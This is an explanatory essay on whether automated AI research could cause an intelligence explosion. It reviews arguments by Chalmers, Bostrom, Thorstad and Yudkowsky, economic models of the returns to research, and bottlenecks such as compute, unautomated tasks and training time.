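| As intelligence rises, recalcitrance | Time to first doubling | Time to a thousandfold increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| falls in inverse proportion | 7.5 months | just under 18 months |
| stays the same | 10.5 months | about 13 years |
| rises in proportion | 15 months | more than 2,000 years |

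The first doubling takes roughly a year in all three cases. Someone who watched only that doubling would have trouble telling whether the next few years would bring superintelligence or very little.

Bostrom gave several reasons to expect low recalcitrance. For example, people could run the system on more hardware or have it read the entire Library of Congress. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* found this argument weak because such gains come only once and people had probably already used up most of them. The commenter underestimated the remaining gains. AI companies have since improved their models greatly by training them on an enormous amount of text. But this took years, many rounds of training and a great deal of money, which fits a moderate or slow takeoff better than a fast one.

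### Does design ability keep up with intelligence?

Premise 3 depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He saw that the thesis might fail, because if the gains halved with each generation, they would soon become negligible.

A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences parodied Good's argument in a way that shows how much it depends on the size of each gain. In the parody, a superteacher is better at teaching than any existing teacher. Because teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, the superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone would believe this. A teacher who is 10% better doesn't necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and pupils' brains have limits. AI has no such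 fixed limit on the size of its brain, but Good's reasoning alone doesn't show that each gain will be as large as the last.

Chalmers's main evidence was the example of Alan Turing. He suggested that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing helped to design the computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but couldn't have designed a computer, so intelligence and design ability are different things.

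Chalmers has a good answer to the second objection. His argument needs only some ability that helps to produce more of itself, such as programming, and that ability doesn't have to be intelligence. If better programmers can build still better programmers, programming ability will explode, and other abilities will follow to the extent that they are linked to it. Thorstad replies that Turing's machines had no design ability, so they can't be evidence for this version. He is right about Turing's machines, but today's AI systems can write code and run experiments, so researchers can now measure whether better systems produce proportionately better successors.

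Thorstad also has more general reasons to doubt premise 3. He is willing to grant that AI may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that growth could stay fast enough for long enough to take machines far beyond it. He notes that a well-known 1960 model of world population, which fitted past data well, predicted that the population would become infinite in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2026 there are a little over eight billion people. He expects AI growth to slow too, as good ideas become harder to find and as progress runs into physical limits and other bottlenecks. For example, if you can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process gets only ten times faster.

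Bales and colleagues reply that the proportionality thesis only has to hold for enough steps to reach AI++, and that the gains can come slowly and indirectly, for instance when an AI system gives human engineers a useful idea. The first part of this reply is strong. Thorstad himself allows that diminishing returns may not matter much for research that goes only a little beyond present knowledge, and a few years of progress in a few months would need far less growth than AI++. But the second part means giving up the claim that growth would be fast. If each improvement takes years of trial and error, 49 of them would take a very long time.

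Chalmers also argued that even if intelligence soon reached a limit, machines could still become faster and more numerous. A system that could do in one second what hundreds of Manhattan Project scientists did in five years would be far beyond any human, even if none of its thoughts were cleverer than theirs. Like Yudkowsky's series, though, this argument leaves out physical work, such as building reactors and enriching uranium, which the Manhattan Project also had to do.

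### The trouble with measuring intelligence

Thorstad's sharpest criticism of Bostrom is that recalcitrance has historically been rising. He points out that doubling the capacity of chips took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Bostrom had illustrated falling recalcitrance by supposing that computers had doubled in ability every 18 months with roughly constant effort.

Thorstad's conclusion doesn't follow from the figure of 18 alone. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit, and a doubling in 2014 added more than a million times as many transistors as a doubling in 1971, so recalcitrance per transistor fell enormously. His conclusion also depends on his claim that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million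 times more intelligent. Thorstad also cites research that found that exponential growth in computing power brought linear gains in Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil, as it did in chess ratings.

But "linear" depends on the scale. In chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as the opponent in games between them. Steady gains in rating therefore mean exponential gains in the odds of winning. Chalmers had noticed more generally that for any measure of intelligence that explodes, there is another, such as its logarithm, that doesn't. He answered that the measure must roughly match our ordinary idea of intelligence. Bales and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because we may be able to say that one system is more intelligent than another but not that it is 10% more intelligent or twice as intelligent. If so, "proportionate"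 has no meaning here, and the proportionality thesis is neither true nor false.

This problem leaves Chalmers without a clear premise 3 and Thorstad without a clear trend to set against it. Thorstad's most secure point is that the burden of proof falls on those who predict sustained explosive growth, because such growth would be extraordinary. They need strong evidence, and he thinks Chalmers and Bostrom didn't provide it. Thorstad's 2022 working paper of the same title called their assumptions about growth "implausible", while the published version calls them "undersupported". The weaker claim still counts against calling an explosion inevitable, though it leaves open that one might happen.

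Chalmers suspected that his argument largely depended on the proportionality thesis, and he was disappointed that none of his 26 commentators concentrated on it. Yudkowsky (2013) took up the question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a paper on the returns on reinvested intelligence. He proposed that people on each side write down the curve of returns they had in mind so that others could test it against the evidence.

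Later economic work took up premise 3 in this form. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), for example, uses evidence about past research to argue that feedback from automated AI research could overcome diminishing returns. Economists can avoid much of the trouble with measuring intelligence by comparing research effort with the compute that better software saves, both of which they can count.

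## The economists' condition for runaway progress, 2013 to 2026

Developers can reinvest AI gains in larger or faster computers or in better algorithms. To show how much can depend on the size of the return, Yudkowsky described in his 2013 paper the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in December 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. Physicists write k for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. Fermi's team raised k to 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later. Each doubling took that long only because a few of the neutrons came out late. Without that delay, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. The speed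 of a feedback loop therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as how much it adds.

Yudkowsky sketched three possibilities for AI:

- With k below 1, each small gain in performance takes vastly more computing than the last. Millions of artificial copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only slightly more than one, and nobody would find them worth building.
- With k just above 1, AI joins a world economy that already reinvests its discoveries, and growth speeds up gradually. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
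- With k far above 1, an AI system that rewrites its own software improves much faster than people could build new chip factories.

Yudkowsky favoured the last of these, partly because of human evolution. Evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had from the more ape-like *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains apparently didn't become drastically harder to produce. But this is evidence about natural selection, and the difficulty of finding better training methods may grow at a quite different rate for engineers. Yudkowsky admitted that Fermi had understood uranium far better than anyone understood thinking. He also expected economics to be a better guide than physics, because an AI system might look for ways around an obstacle and uranium doesn't.

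### Ideas that get harder to find

Economists already had a model of how past research affects new research. Charles Jones published it in 1995 to explain why economic growth had stayed fairly steady while the number of researchers had risen enormously. In his model, each new idea is harder to find than the last. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that technology in this model can't keep growing exponentially if the number of researchers stays the same. Sustained exponential growth requires a growing population to supply more researchers.

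In a paper first circulated in 2017, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones asked what AI would do to such a model. If machines can do research, the supply of researchers no longer depends on the birth rate. Growth then fades if the supply of research grows more slowly than the difficulty of finding ideas, holds steady if the two grow equally fast, and accelerates if the supply of research grows faster. They also distinguished growth that speeds up forever from growth that reaches infinity on a definite date. They emphasised full automation because rapid progress on some tasks can't sustain growth while other essential tasks lag behind, as Tadepalli (2026) puts it in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

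In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured how quickly new ideas become harder to find. In fields including farming, medicine and computer chips, it took more and more research to keep up the same rate of progress. For the American economy as a whole, they found that productivity doubles about 0.32 times for each doubling of research effort, according to *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* by the research group Epoch AI. This means that twice as much research makes the economy about 25% more productive. When Epoch AI repeated the calculation, it got 0.25 doublings instead of 0.32.

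Chips look very different. Thorstad cites Bloom and colleagues' figure that chip research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, which is about four doublings. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, or about 21 times. So ideas were getting harder to find, but each doubling of effort still produced about five doublings of transistor count. Evidence of diminishing returns therefore can't rule out an intelligence explosion unless it also shows how steeply returns diminish.

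### The condition

Most models of automated AI research use Jones's equation, with software in place of technology in general. Chan and colleagues write it as:

- dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The symbols mean:

- A is software quality. If a new algorithm gets the same result from half as much compute, A doubles.
- dA/dt is the rate at which A rises over time (t).
- E is research effort, the effective amount of labour that goes into improving the software.
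- λ (lambda) is how much a larger workforce helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, they never do. If β is 1, then each time software quality doubles, the same workforce improves it only half as fast in percentage terms.

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate of software quality:

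- growth rate = E^λ / A^β

While people do the research, E depends mainly on how many of them companies hire. Under full automation, it depends on A. If AI systems come to need half as much compute to run, the same chips can run twice as many of them. So E = kA, where k is now a constant that reflects the number of chips and has nothing to do with neutrons. Putting this into the equation gives:

- growth rate = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

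Each time software quality doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ, and the harder ideas divide it by 2^β. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. Economists usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues at the same exponential rate if r is exactly 1, and fades if r is below 1. (Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, which crosses 1 at the same point.)

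Economists can estimate r before any research has been automated. Suppose that human research effort and software quality have both been growing at steady rates. Then E^λ and A^β must have been growing equally fast, because otherwise the growth rate of A would have changed. Software quality has therefore doubled r times for each doubling of effort, so r is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of effort. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) write in *Estimating Idea Production* that Bloom and colleagues used this method, and that it is good enough for a rough estimate.

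In these terms, Solomonoff's equations and Yudkowsky's halving series both have λ = 1 and β = 0, so both must reach infinity.

### A fast case and a slow one

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.4. The values of λ and β are averages of estimates for three fields of AI research in Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Chan and colleagues assume the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long it takes better software to halve the compute needed for training. Since λ − β is 0.39, each doubling makes progress 2^0.39, or about 1.31, times as fast, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

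The table compares this with two cases in which β is the same but a larger workforce helps less.

| Doubling of software quality | λ = 1.40, r ≈ 1.4 | λ = 1.01, r = 1 | λ = 0.70, r ≈ 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 2nd | 3.4 months | 4.5 months | 5.6 months |
| 3rd | 2.6 months | 4.5 months | 6.9 months |
| 5th | 1.5 months | 4.5 months | 10.6 months |
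| 9th | about 2 weeks | 4.5 months | about 2 years |
| All nine | about 17 months | about 3.4 years | about 9.3 years |

After nine doublings, software is 512 times as good. In Chan and colleagues' case, progress is by then more than ten times as fast as it is today. Their model would fit infinitely many further doublings into less than two more months, so the equation must stop being true at around this point. With r at 0.7, AI systems are still doing all the research after nine doublings and the software is still improving, but progress has slowed to less than a fifth of today's pace.

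The 17-month figure depends on λ as well as r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if each researcher did better work when there were more of them. Ho and Whitfill call a λ above 1 unrealistic. They say the data are too poor to pin down λ and β separately, and hope that the ratio is more reliable. But the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β. If r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months when λ is 1 and nearly four years when λ is 0.5.

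However, the example leaves out the jump in research effort when AI systems first take over. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) expect that the equivalent of millions of top researchers will be available by then, and guess that software would start doubling every month or two. If the first doubling took one month and everything else in Chan and colleagues' example stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take less than four months.

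Even if software progress slows over time, a fast start can produce large gains. In one case Eth and Davidson consider, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. In a more extreme case, r is 0.9 and the first doubling takes three days. Software then doubles 30 times in a year, which they count as about five years of progress at today's rate, and about 23 of those doublings come in the first six months. Acceleration can't sustain itself when r is below 1, but one very large initial jump could still bring years of progress in months, which is an intelligence explosion in the looser sense.

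### Estimates from past research

The best data come from computer chess. Volunteers have improved Stockfish, a free chess program, continually since 2013, and they record how much stronger each change makes it. Erdil and colleagues converted those gains into equivalent savings in computing time. They measured research effort by the number of tests the developers ran on proposed changes. They estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence against runaway progress, because the estimate is below 1 but too uncertain to rule out a value above 1.

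For other kinds of software, researchers usually have only an average rate of improvement over several years. Erdil and colleagues therefore started from a wide range of possible values and narrowed it using that average and the number of people publishing in the field. Their central estimates were all above 1, but none was clearly above it. Epoch AI still puts more weight on chess, where the data are better. Eth and Davidson put more weight on image recognition because it relies on deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, while the chess program mostly didn't. Both positions are reasonable, because it is unclear whether better data matter more than closer similarity to today's AI.

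The compute needed to train a system to recognise images halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Eth and Davidson take an r of 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4, from Epoch AI's analysis of that trend. As a rough check, they also compare the typical algorithm's improvement of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates, which suggests an r of about 4. They warn against relying much on this second estimate, partly because only some programmers work on algorithms.

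Eth and Davidson then adjust for two things missing from the data. Developers improve models after the main training run, and new models can do things that old ones couldn't do at all. They think each of these might double r, which brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. Allowing for a fixed supply of chips lowers it to between 0.5 and 2. They put the chance of a software-driven explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming AI can do all the research and people don't intervene. The adjustments are larger than the gap between most of the estimates and 1, so the answer depends at least as much on judgement as on data.

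Ho and Whitfill repeated the exercise a few months later and added language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field.

| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | about 1.2 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
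| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

All three central estimates are above 1, but two of the intervals reach well below it. The estimate for language models is the most relevant, and the lower end of its interval is just above 1. The true uncertainty is wider than these intervals show, because calculating them requires assuming that the equation is right and that papers are a fair measure of effort.

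### Doubts about the estimates

Research effort is hard to measure. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the price of light, which has excellent records, but gave up because they couldn't decide which research to count. Generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all helped lower it.

AI has the same problem. Nearly all language models use a design called the transformer, which relies on a technique for training very deep networks that came largely from computer vision. Counting only language papers leaves out that work, but counting all computer vision papers would include many that never helped language models. If the missing work grew more slowly than the counted work, the true r is higher than the estimates, and if it grew faster, the true r is lower. More worryingly, Erdil and colleagues report that often no available measure of effort explains the data significantly better than assuming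 that effort makes no difference.

Compute is a bigger problem, because it grew at the same time as the workforce. Some of the progress that these estimates credit to researchers may have come from having more chips for experiments. In Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI between 2022 and 2025, staff grew about 2.3-fold each year and spending on compute about 3.7-fold, while the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard fell about threefold. Comparing the efficiency gain with staff alone gives an r of about 1.3. But if compute makes up two-thirds of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill estimate from OpenAI's budget, r is just below 1. After full automation, the number of chips might hardly increase. Ho and Whitfill find that, on one simple assumption about how well labour can replace compute, this would cut r to a third of its value and put all their estimates below 1.

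Growing compute may also have made some discoveries possible. Tadepalli cites work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older kinds of model with and without particular improvements. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Nearly all of it came from changes that help more as training runs get larger. Changes that help equally at any size contributed only a factor of about 2.6. A company that stopped adding chips would keep its existing gains, but its researchers could no longer pick the easiest improvements at a new, larger scale, as researchers have repeatedly done.

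Even a perfect estimate of r would come from conditions very unlike an intelligence explosion, in which research effort would grow many times over within months. Economists have tested Jones's equation mainly on growth of a few percent a year. Ho and Whitfill point out that the equation also puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once.

### More researchers or better ones

The estimates of r mostly measure reductions in the compute needed to get the same result. Ord therefore calls the process in these models an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a "labour explosion", because the number of AI researchers grows while each one stays as able as before. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world. Tadepalli similarly points out that, in the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would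 do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

This objection is weaker after full automation, when every copy can by definition do all of a human researcher's work. Ord thinks the standard model may then be a lower bound, since AI systems could work on becoming more intelligent whenever that was more useful than becoming cheaper. Chan and colleagues agree that r could be higher if one genius is worth more than any number of mediocre researchers. But r could also be lower. Ho and Whitfill suggest that intelligence has probably grown much more slowly than efficiency, so an estimate that measured output by intelligence would show less progress for the same effort.

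Tadepalli's model separates capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research that each unit of compute produces on those tasks. Acceleration sustains itself only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI systems finish their tasks quickly, but people still have to finish the rest before the research can move on. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same chips over more and more tasks. Each condition has its own version of r, and both must be above 1. In this model people always do some of the research, so acceleration could become self-sustaining before full automation.

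Tadepalli estimates the returns to research on AI efficiency from two growth rates. AI gets about 2.5-fold cheaper to run at a given standard each year, while research staff grows about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the first figure by the logarithm of the second gives returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. If returns were just 7% lower, progress would fade.

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software. From the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks, he calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He estimates capability returns at 3.45,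 with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

This looks well above 1, but that depends on assuming that an AI company's work resembles METR's tasks and that longer tasks are always harder. Choosing between two research directions may take an expert five minutes and still be among the last things AI learns to do well.

Tadepalli also ran 200,000 simulations, each with values drawn from the range that published evidence allows. Both conditions held in 49% of them. He says this is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too weak to estimate that probability and the model leaves out the compute that experiments need. He puts more trust in the finding that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the rate of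 efficiency gains differ by a factor of ten, so measuring it better would do more to settle the question than measuring anything else in the model better.

### Why r has to fall

All the worked examples so far keep r constant, but r must eventually fall. A given set of chips can run only a finite number of different programs, and one must be the best. As software approaches that limit, further research improves it less and less, and at the limit r is 0. Eth and Davidson add that r could start falling long before then, and that the earlier full automation arrives, the less r will have fallen.

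Ord shows that r could also drift down towards 1 without falling below it. If dA/dt = A × log A, for instance, progress keeps accelerating but never reaches infinity. The usual equation leaves out such cases because it allows only for progress that fades, grows exponentially or becomes infinite on a definite date.

Nobody knows how far away the limit is. Eth and Davidson estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 calculations by adulthood, roughly a hundredth of what the largest AI training runs used by early 2025. This suggests that AI could learn at least a hundred times more efficiently than it did then. But a baby's brain starts with a structure that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce, so the comparison may exaggerate the room for improvement. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, assume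 that efficiency could still improve by a factor of between 10^6 and 10^16.

Even that much room may not be enough if r falls steadily. Suppose that software can improve another millionfold, or about 20 doublings. Suppose also that r falls by the same amount with each doubling, from Chan and colleagues' value of about 1.4 to 0 at the limit, while β stays at 1.01. Then r drops below 1 after five or six doublings, and progress never gets much faster than twice its starting pace. With room for 16 factors of ten, or 53 doublings, r drops below 1 after about 15, and progress peaks at about seven times its starting pace. But if r stayed near 1.4 until software was close to the limit, even a millionfold improvement would be more than enough for the tenfold speed-up, which takes fewer than nine doublings.

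## Limits from experiments, time and unautomated tasks, 2023 to 2026

The equation behind these estimates has only one input, the effort of researchers. AI research also needs chips for experiments, time for training runs to finish, data to train on and, for now, people to do the tasks that AI can't. Any of these could prevent runaway progress even if r is well above 1.

### Chips for experiments

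If a company had a hundred times as many researchers but the same number of chips, its research would speed up only to the extent that more thinking could replace experiments. The researchers could, for example, choose and design each experiment more carefully.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If wages double relative to the price of compute, a company that wants to keep its costs down will use more compute per researcher. It will use four times as much if σ is 2, but only about 1.4 times as much if σ is 0.5, because compute is then a poor replacement for people. The usual formula, with compute (C) and labour (L) given equal weight, is:

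- research effort = (½C^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 1, this becomes the square root of C × L. The table keeps compute at 1 and increases only the number of researchers.

| Researchers | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | just under 2 | 100 | 2,550 |

If σ is below 1, research progress has a ceiling, however many researchers there are. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derived the conditions for runaway progress. If σ is above 1, r must still be above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research effort must be above 1. If σ is below 1, progress runs away only if discoveries become easier to find as software improves. In that case human researchers could have started an explosion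 without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

They then tried to estimate σ from 27 yearly records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how each company's research compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Their first model uses the raw amount of compute, and σ comes out at 2.58. Their second model instead uses the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest training run, and σ comes out at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

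The answer reverses because compute got cheaper while near-full-size experiments got more expensive. If the price of compute halves but the largest training run becomes ten times bigger, a full-size experiment costs five times as much. Throughout the period, the companies shifted their spending from wages to compute. This suggests that compute can replace people if the companies were buying raw compute, which had become cheaper. But if they were buying near-full-size experiments, they were spending more on something that had become more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

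It's hard to know which model to believe. The first has better data, but if it were right, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate, and the estimate changed completely. The second model's data has a serious flaw. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. As a result, the number of near-full-size experiments never changes in their data, even though the second model is supposed to explain how companies chose that number.

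The main reply to the compute objection is that experiments needn't be large. Researchers already predict how a big model will perform by extrapolating from much smaller ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size is just as informative, a company can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-size test. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage, however large, doesn't affect whether an explosion happens. The reply works only if extrapolation keeps improving. If σ is zero and researchers are abundant, the values of λ and β that Chan and colleagues use imply that each doubling of software quality must also shrink the smallest useful experiment by about 40%.

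Nobody knows whether AI researchers could keep that up. Gundlach and colleagues found that most past gains in efficiency came from changes that help more at larger scale, which is discouraging because small tests are likely to miss such changes. Chan and colleagues suggest other ways around the problem, such as approaches that need less compute and algorithms that researchers can improve without experiments. They consider the evidence on compute mixed.

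Buying more chips would help too, but slowly. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a best guess that each further tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the lead time.

### Tasks that AI can't do

People can be a bottleneck in the same way as chips. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025) applies a formula from computer design, Amdahl's law, to scientific research:

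- speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

Here f is the share of the work that AI can speed up, and S is how many times faster AI does it. Suppose AI can do nine months of the work in a ten-month project. The project takes 1.9 months if AI does that work ten times as fast, and 1.09 months if AI does it a hundred times as fast. Even if AI does it instantly, people still need one month for the rest, which gives the tenfold limit that Thorstad mentioned.

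Research that went ten times as fast would fit a year's progress into about five weeks. That is an intelligence explosion in the looser sense, although this limit is often presented as a reason not to expect one. The argument is much stronger if AI can do only half the work, because research could then go at most twice as fast. Each time AI learns to do half of the remaining work, the maximum speed-up doubles, from 10 to 20 to 40.

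The tenfold limit also assumes that research needs every task in fixed proportions. But people can often do more of one task to make up for less of another, for example by running many cheap tests when expert judgement is scarce. Tadepalli allows for this with an elasticity of 0.61 between tasks. In that model, automating 90% of tasks raises the ceiling on research about 370-fold instead of tenfold if AI labour is practically unlimited. However, the 0.61 comes from a model of the whole economy, and nobody has measured the elasticity for AI research.

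*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in several fields at once. Advances in one field help research in others, and a richer economy funds more research in all of them. This can produce an explosion even when no field could sustain one by itself. Suppose a 10% improvement in software leads to a further 6% improvement in software and a 5% improvement in chips, and a 10% improvement in chips leads to a further 6% in chips and 5% in software. If only one field fed back into itself, each round of improvement would be smaller than the last. With both fields helping each other, initial 10% improvements in both lead to 11% improvements in both, then about 12%, and so on.

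Davidson and colleagues found that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth as long as AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. In one simulation, firms fully automate software research but only 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. This is much slower than the software explosions people usually have in mind, and part of the feedback loop depends on factories. Chan and colleagues note that there is no good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

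There is a theoretical reason to doubt that automation will stay fast. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which machines take over tasks by learning from data. In this model, automation always slows down towards the end, even if machines eventually take over everything, because the share of tasks left to people follows a power law. For example, the share might fall to 10% after ten years, 5% after 20 and 2.5% after 40, so that each halving takes twice as long as the one before. In Tadepalli's model, each halving takes the same amount of time, as long as the time horizon keeps growing at a steady rate. The slowdown may be less of a problem in AI research, where systems can generate a lot of their own data. Farboodi, Koh and Xia's model also still produces explosive growth once the economy can accumulate capital.

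### Picking the easy improvements first

AI can also run short of improvements that it is able to find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot in an orchard. The apples are possible improvements to an AI system. The robot picks quickly and cheaply but reaches only the lower branches, while people are slower and can reach the whole tree. The share of apples still on the tree is:

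- apples left = h × e^−(p + a) + (1 − h) × e^−p

Here h is the share within the robot's reach, and p and a are the people's and the robot's effort, each adjusted for picking speed. As a grows, the first term shrinks toward zero and the second does not change.

A robot might be able to reach only 60 of the 100 apples on a tree. Each week it picks half of the apples left within its reach, while a person picks a tenth of all the apples left on an identical tree. After one week the robot has picked 30 apples and the person 10. But the robot can never pick more than 60, and the person overtakes it in the ninth week. Adding a second robot with the same reach would only get those 60 apples picked sooner. In the standard model, by contrast, doubling the number of AI systems always doubles research effort.

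If Cunningham and Shetty are right, each new model produces a burst of improvements and then stalls until people, or a better model, can find harder ones. Their evidence comes from agents working on real AI code. Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to the training of a small language model over two days. About 20 of them worked, and together they made training roughly 11% faster, mostly by adjusting settings. In a public contest to train a model like GPT-2 as quickly as possible, people had cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. AI systems contributed improvements that saved around 1% each. Muon, a new training method that human researchers developed during the contest, saved 21%, and companies have since used it to train much larger models.

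In March 2026, Cunningham and Shetty thought agents could contribute the equivalent of between a week and a month of a professional's work before they stalled. Agents have improved quickly since then. In September, Chan and colleagues cited AI systems that had found better solutions than human experts to a problem in AI safety, and others that sometimes predicted more accurately which research ideas would work.

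The robots' reach also depends on the apples they have already picked, because those apples are improvements that go into the next robot. Their growth sustains itself if every extra centimetre of height brings in enough apples to make the next robot more than a centimetre taller. If the robots come to a part of the tree with few apples, they stop growing until people have picked enough of the higher ones. So an explosion could start and then stall, even with r above 1 on average. This argument applies to the period before full automation, because nothing in the model makes the robots need help once they can reach as high as people can.

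### Waiting for training runs

Even a company with enough chips and no need for people would have to wait for its models to train. Epoch AI found that training times for frontier models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It expects them to stop growing at about nine months, around 2027, because a company planning a longer run would usually do better to start later with improved chips and methods.

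Training doesn't have to stay slow, though. If better software halves the compute needed to train a model, a company can train an equally good one in half the time instead of a better one in the same time. During an explosion it would probably use some of each improvement to shorten training, which leaves less for making the models more capable. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that progress would still accelerate, but more slowly. If training runs last 100 days at the start, Forethought estimates that the explosion takes about three times as long as it would without retraining, and more than ten months except under very extreme assumptions. With 30-day runs it takes about twice as long, and usually more than seven months. These estimates come from a spreadsheet in a rough research note, so they're only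 a guide, but even an explosion that took ten months could produce years' worth of progress in that time.

More generally, Ord argues that infinite growth on a definite date requires infinitely many rounds of the feedback loop before that date, so the time each round takes, which he calls the generation time, must shrink towards zero. Any minimum generation time makes this impossible, however large each improvement is, but growth can still be very fast. If a round never takes less than two weeks, 26 rounds fit into a year, and a 30% improvement in each would multiply the result by about 900. If the improvements also got larger from round to round, growth would be faster than exponential. Ord thinks such fast but finite growth is the normal case and infinite growth the exception.

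*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly finds that once research is fast enough, the length of the development cycle limits how quickly progress can amplify itself. It adds that if improvements spread between companies, the whole industry may be able to sustain an acceleration that no single company could. An estimate for one company may therefore miss an explosion across several.

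### Dividing the work

The economist Phil Trammell takes up Ho and Whitfill's point that the standard equation puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he gives the example of a robot factory. Today's engineers, using today's tools, can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes however many of them join the team, because they have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds.

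More chips let a company run more AI research experiments side by side, but they don't make any of them finish sooner, because some calculations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones. A million researchers would also have to avoid repeating each other's work, since making the same discovery twice adds nothing.

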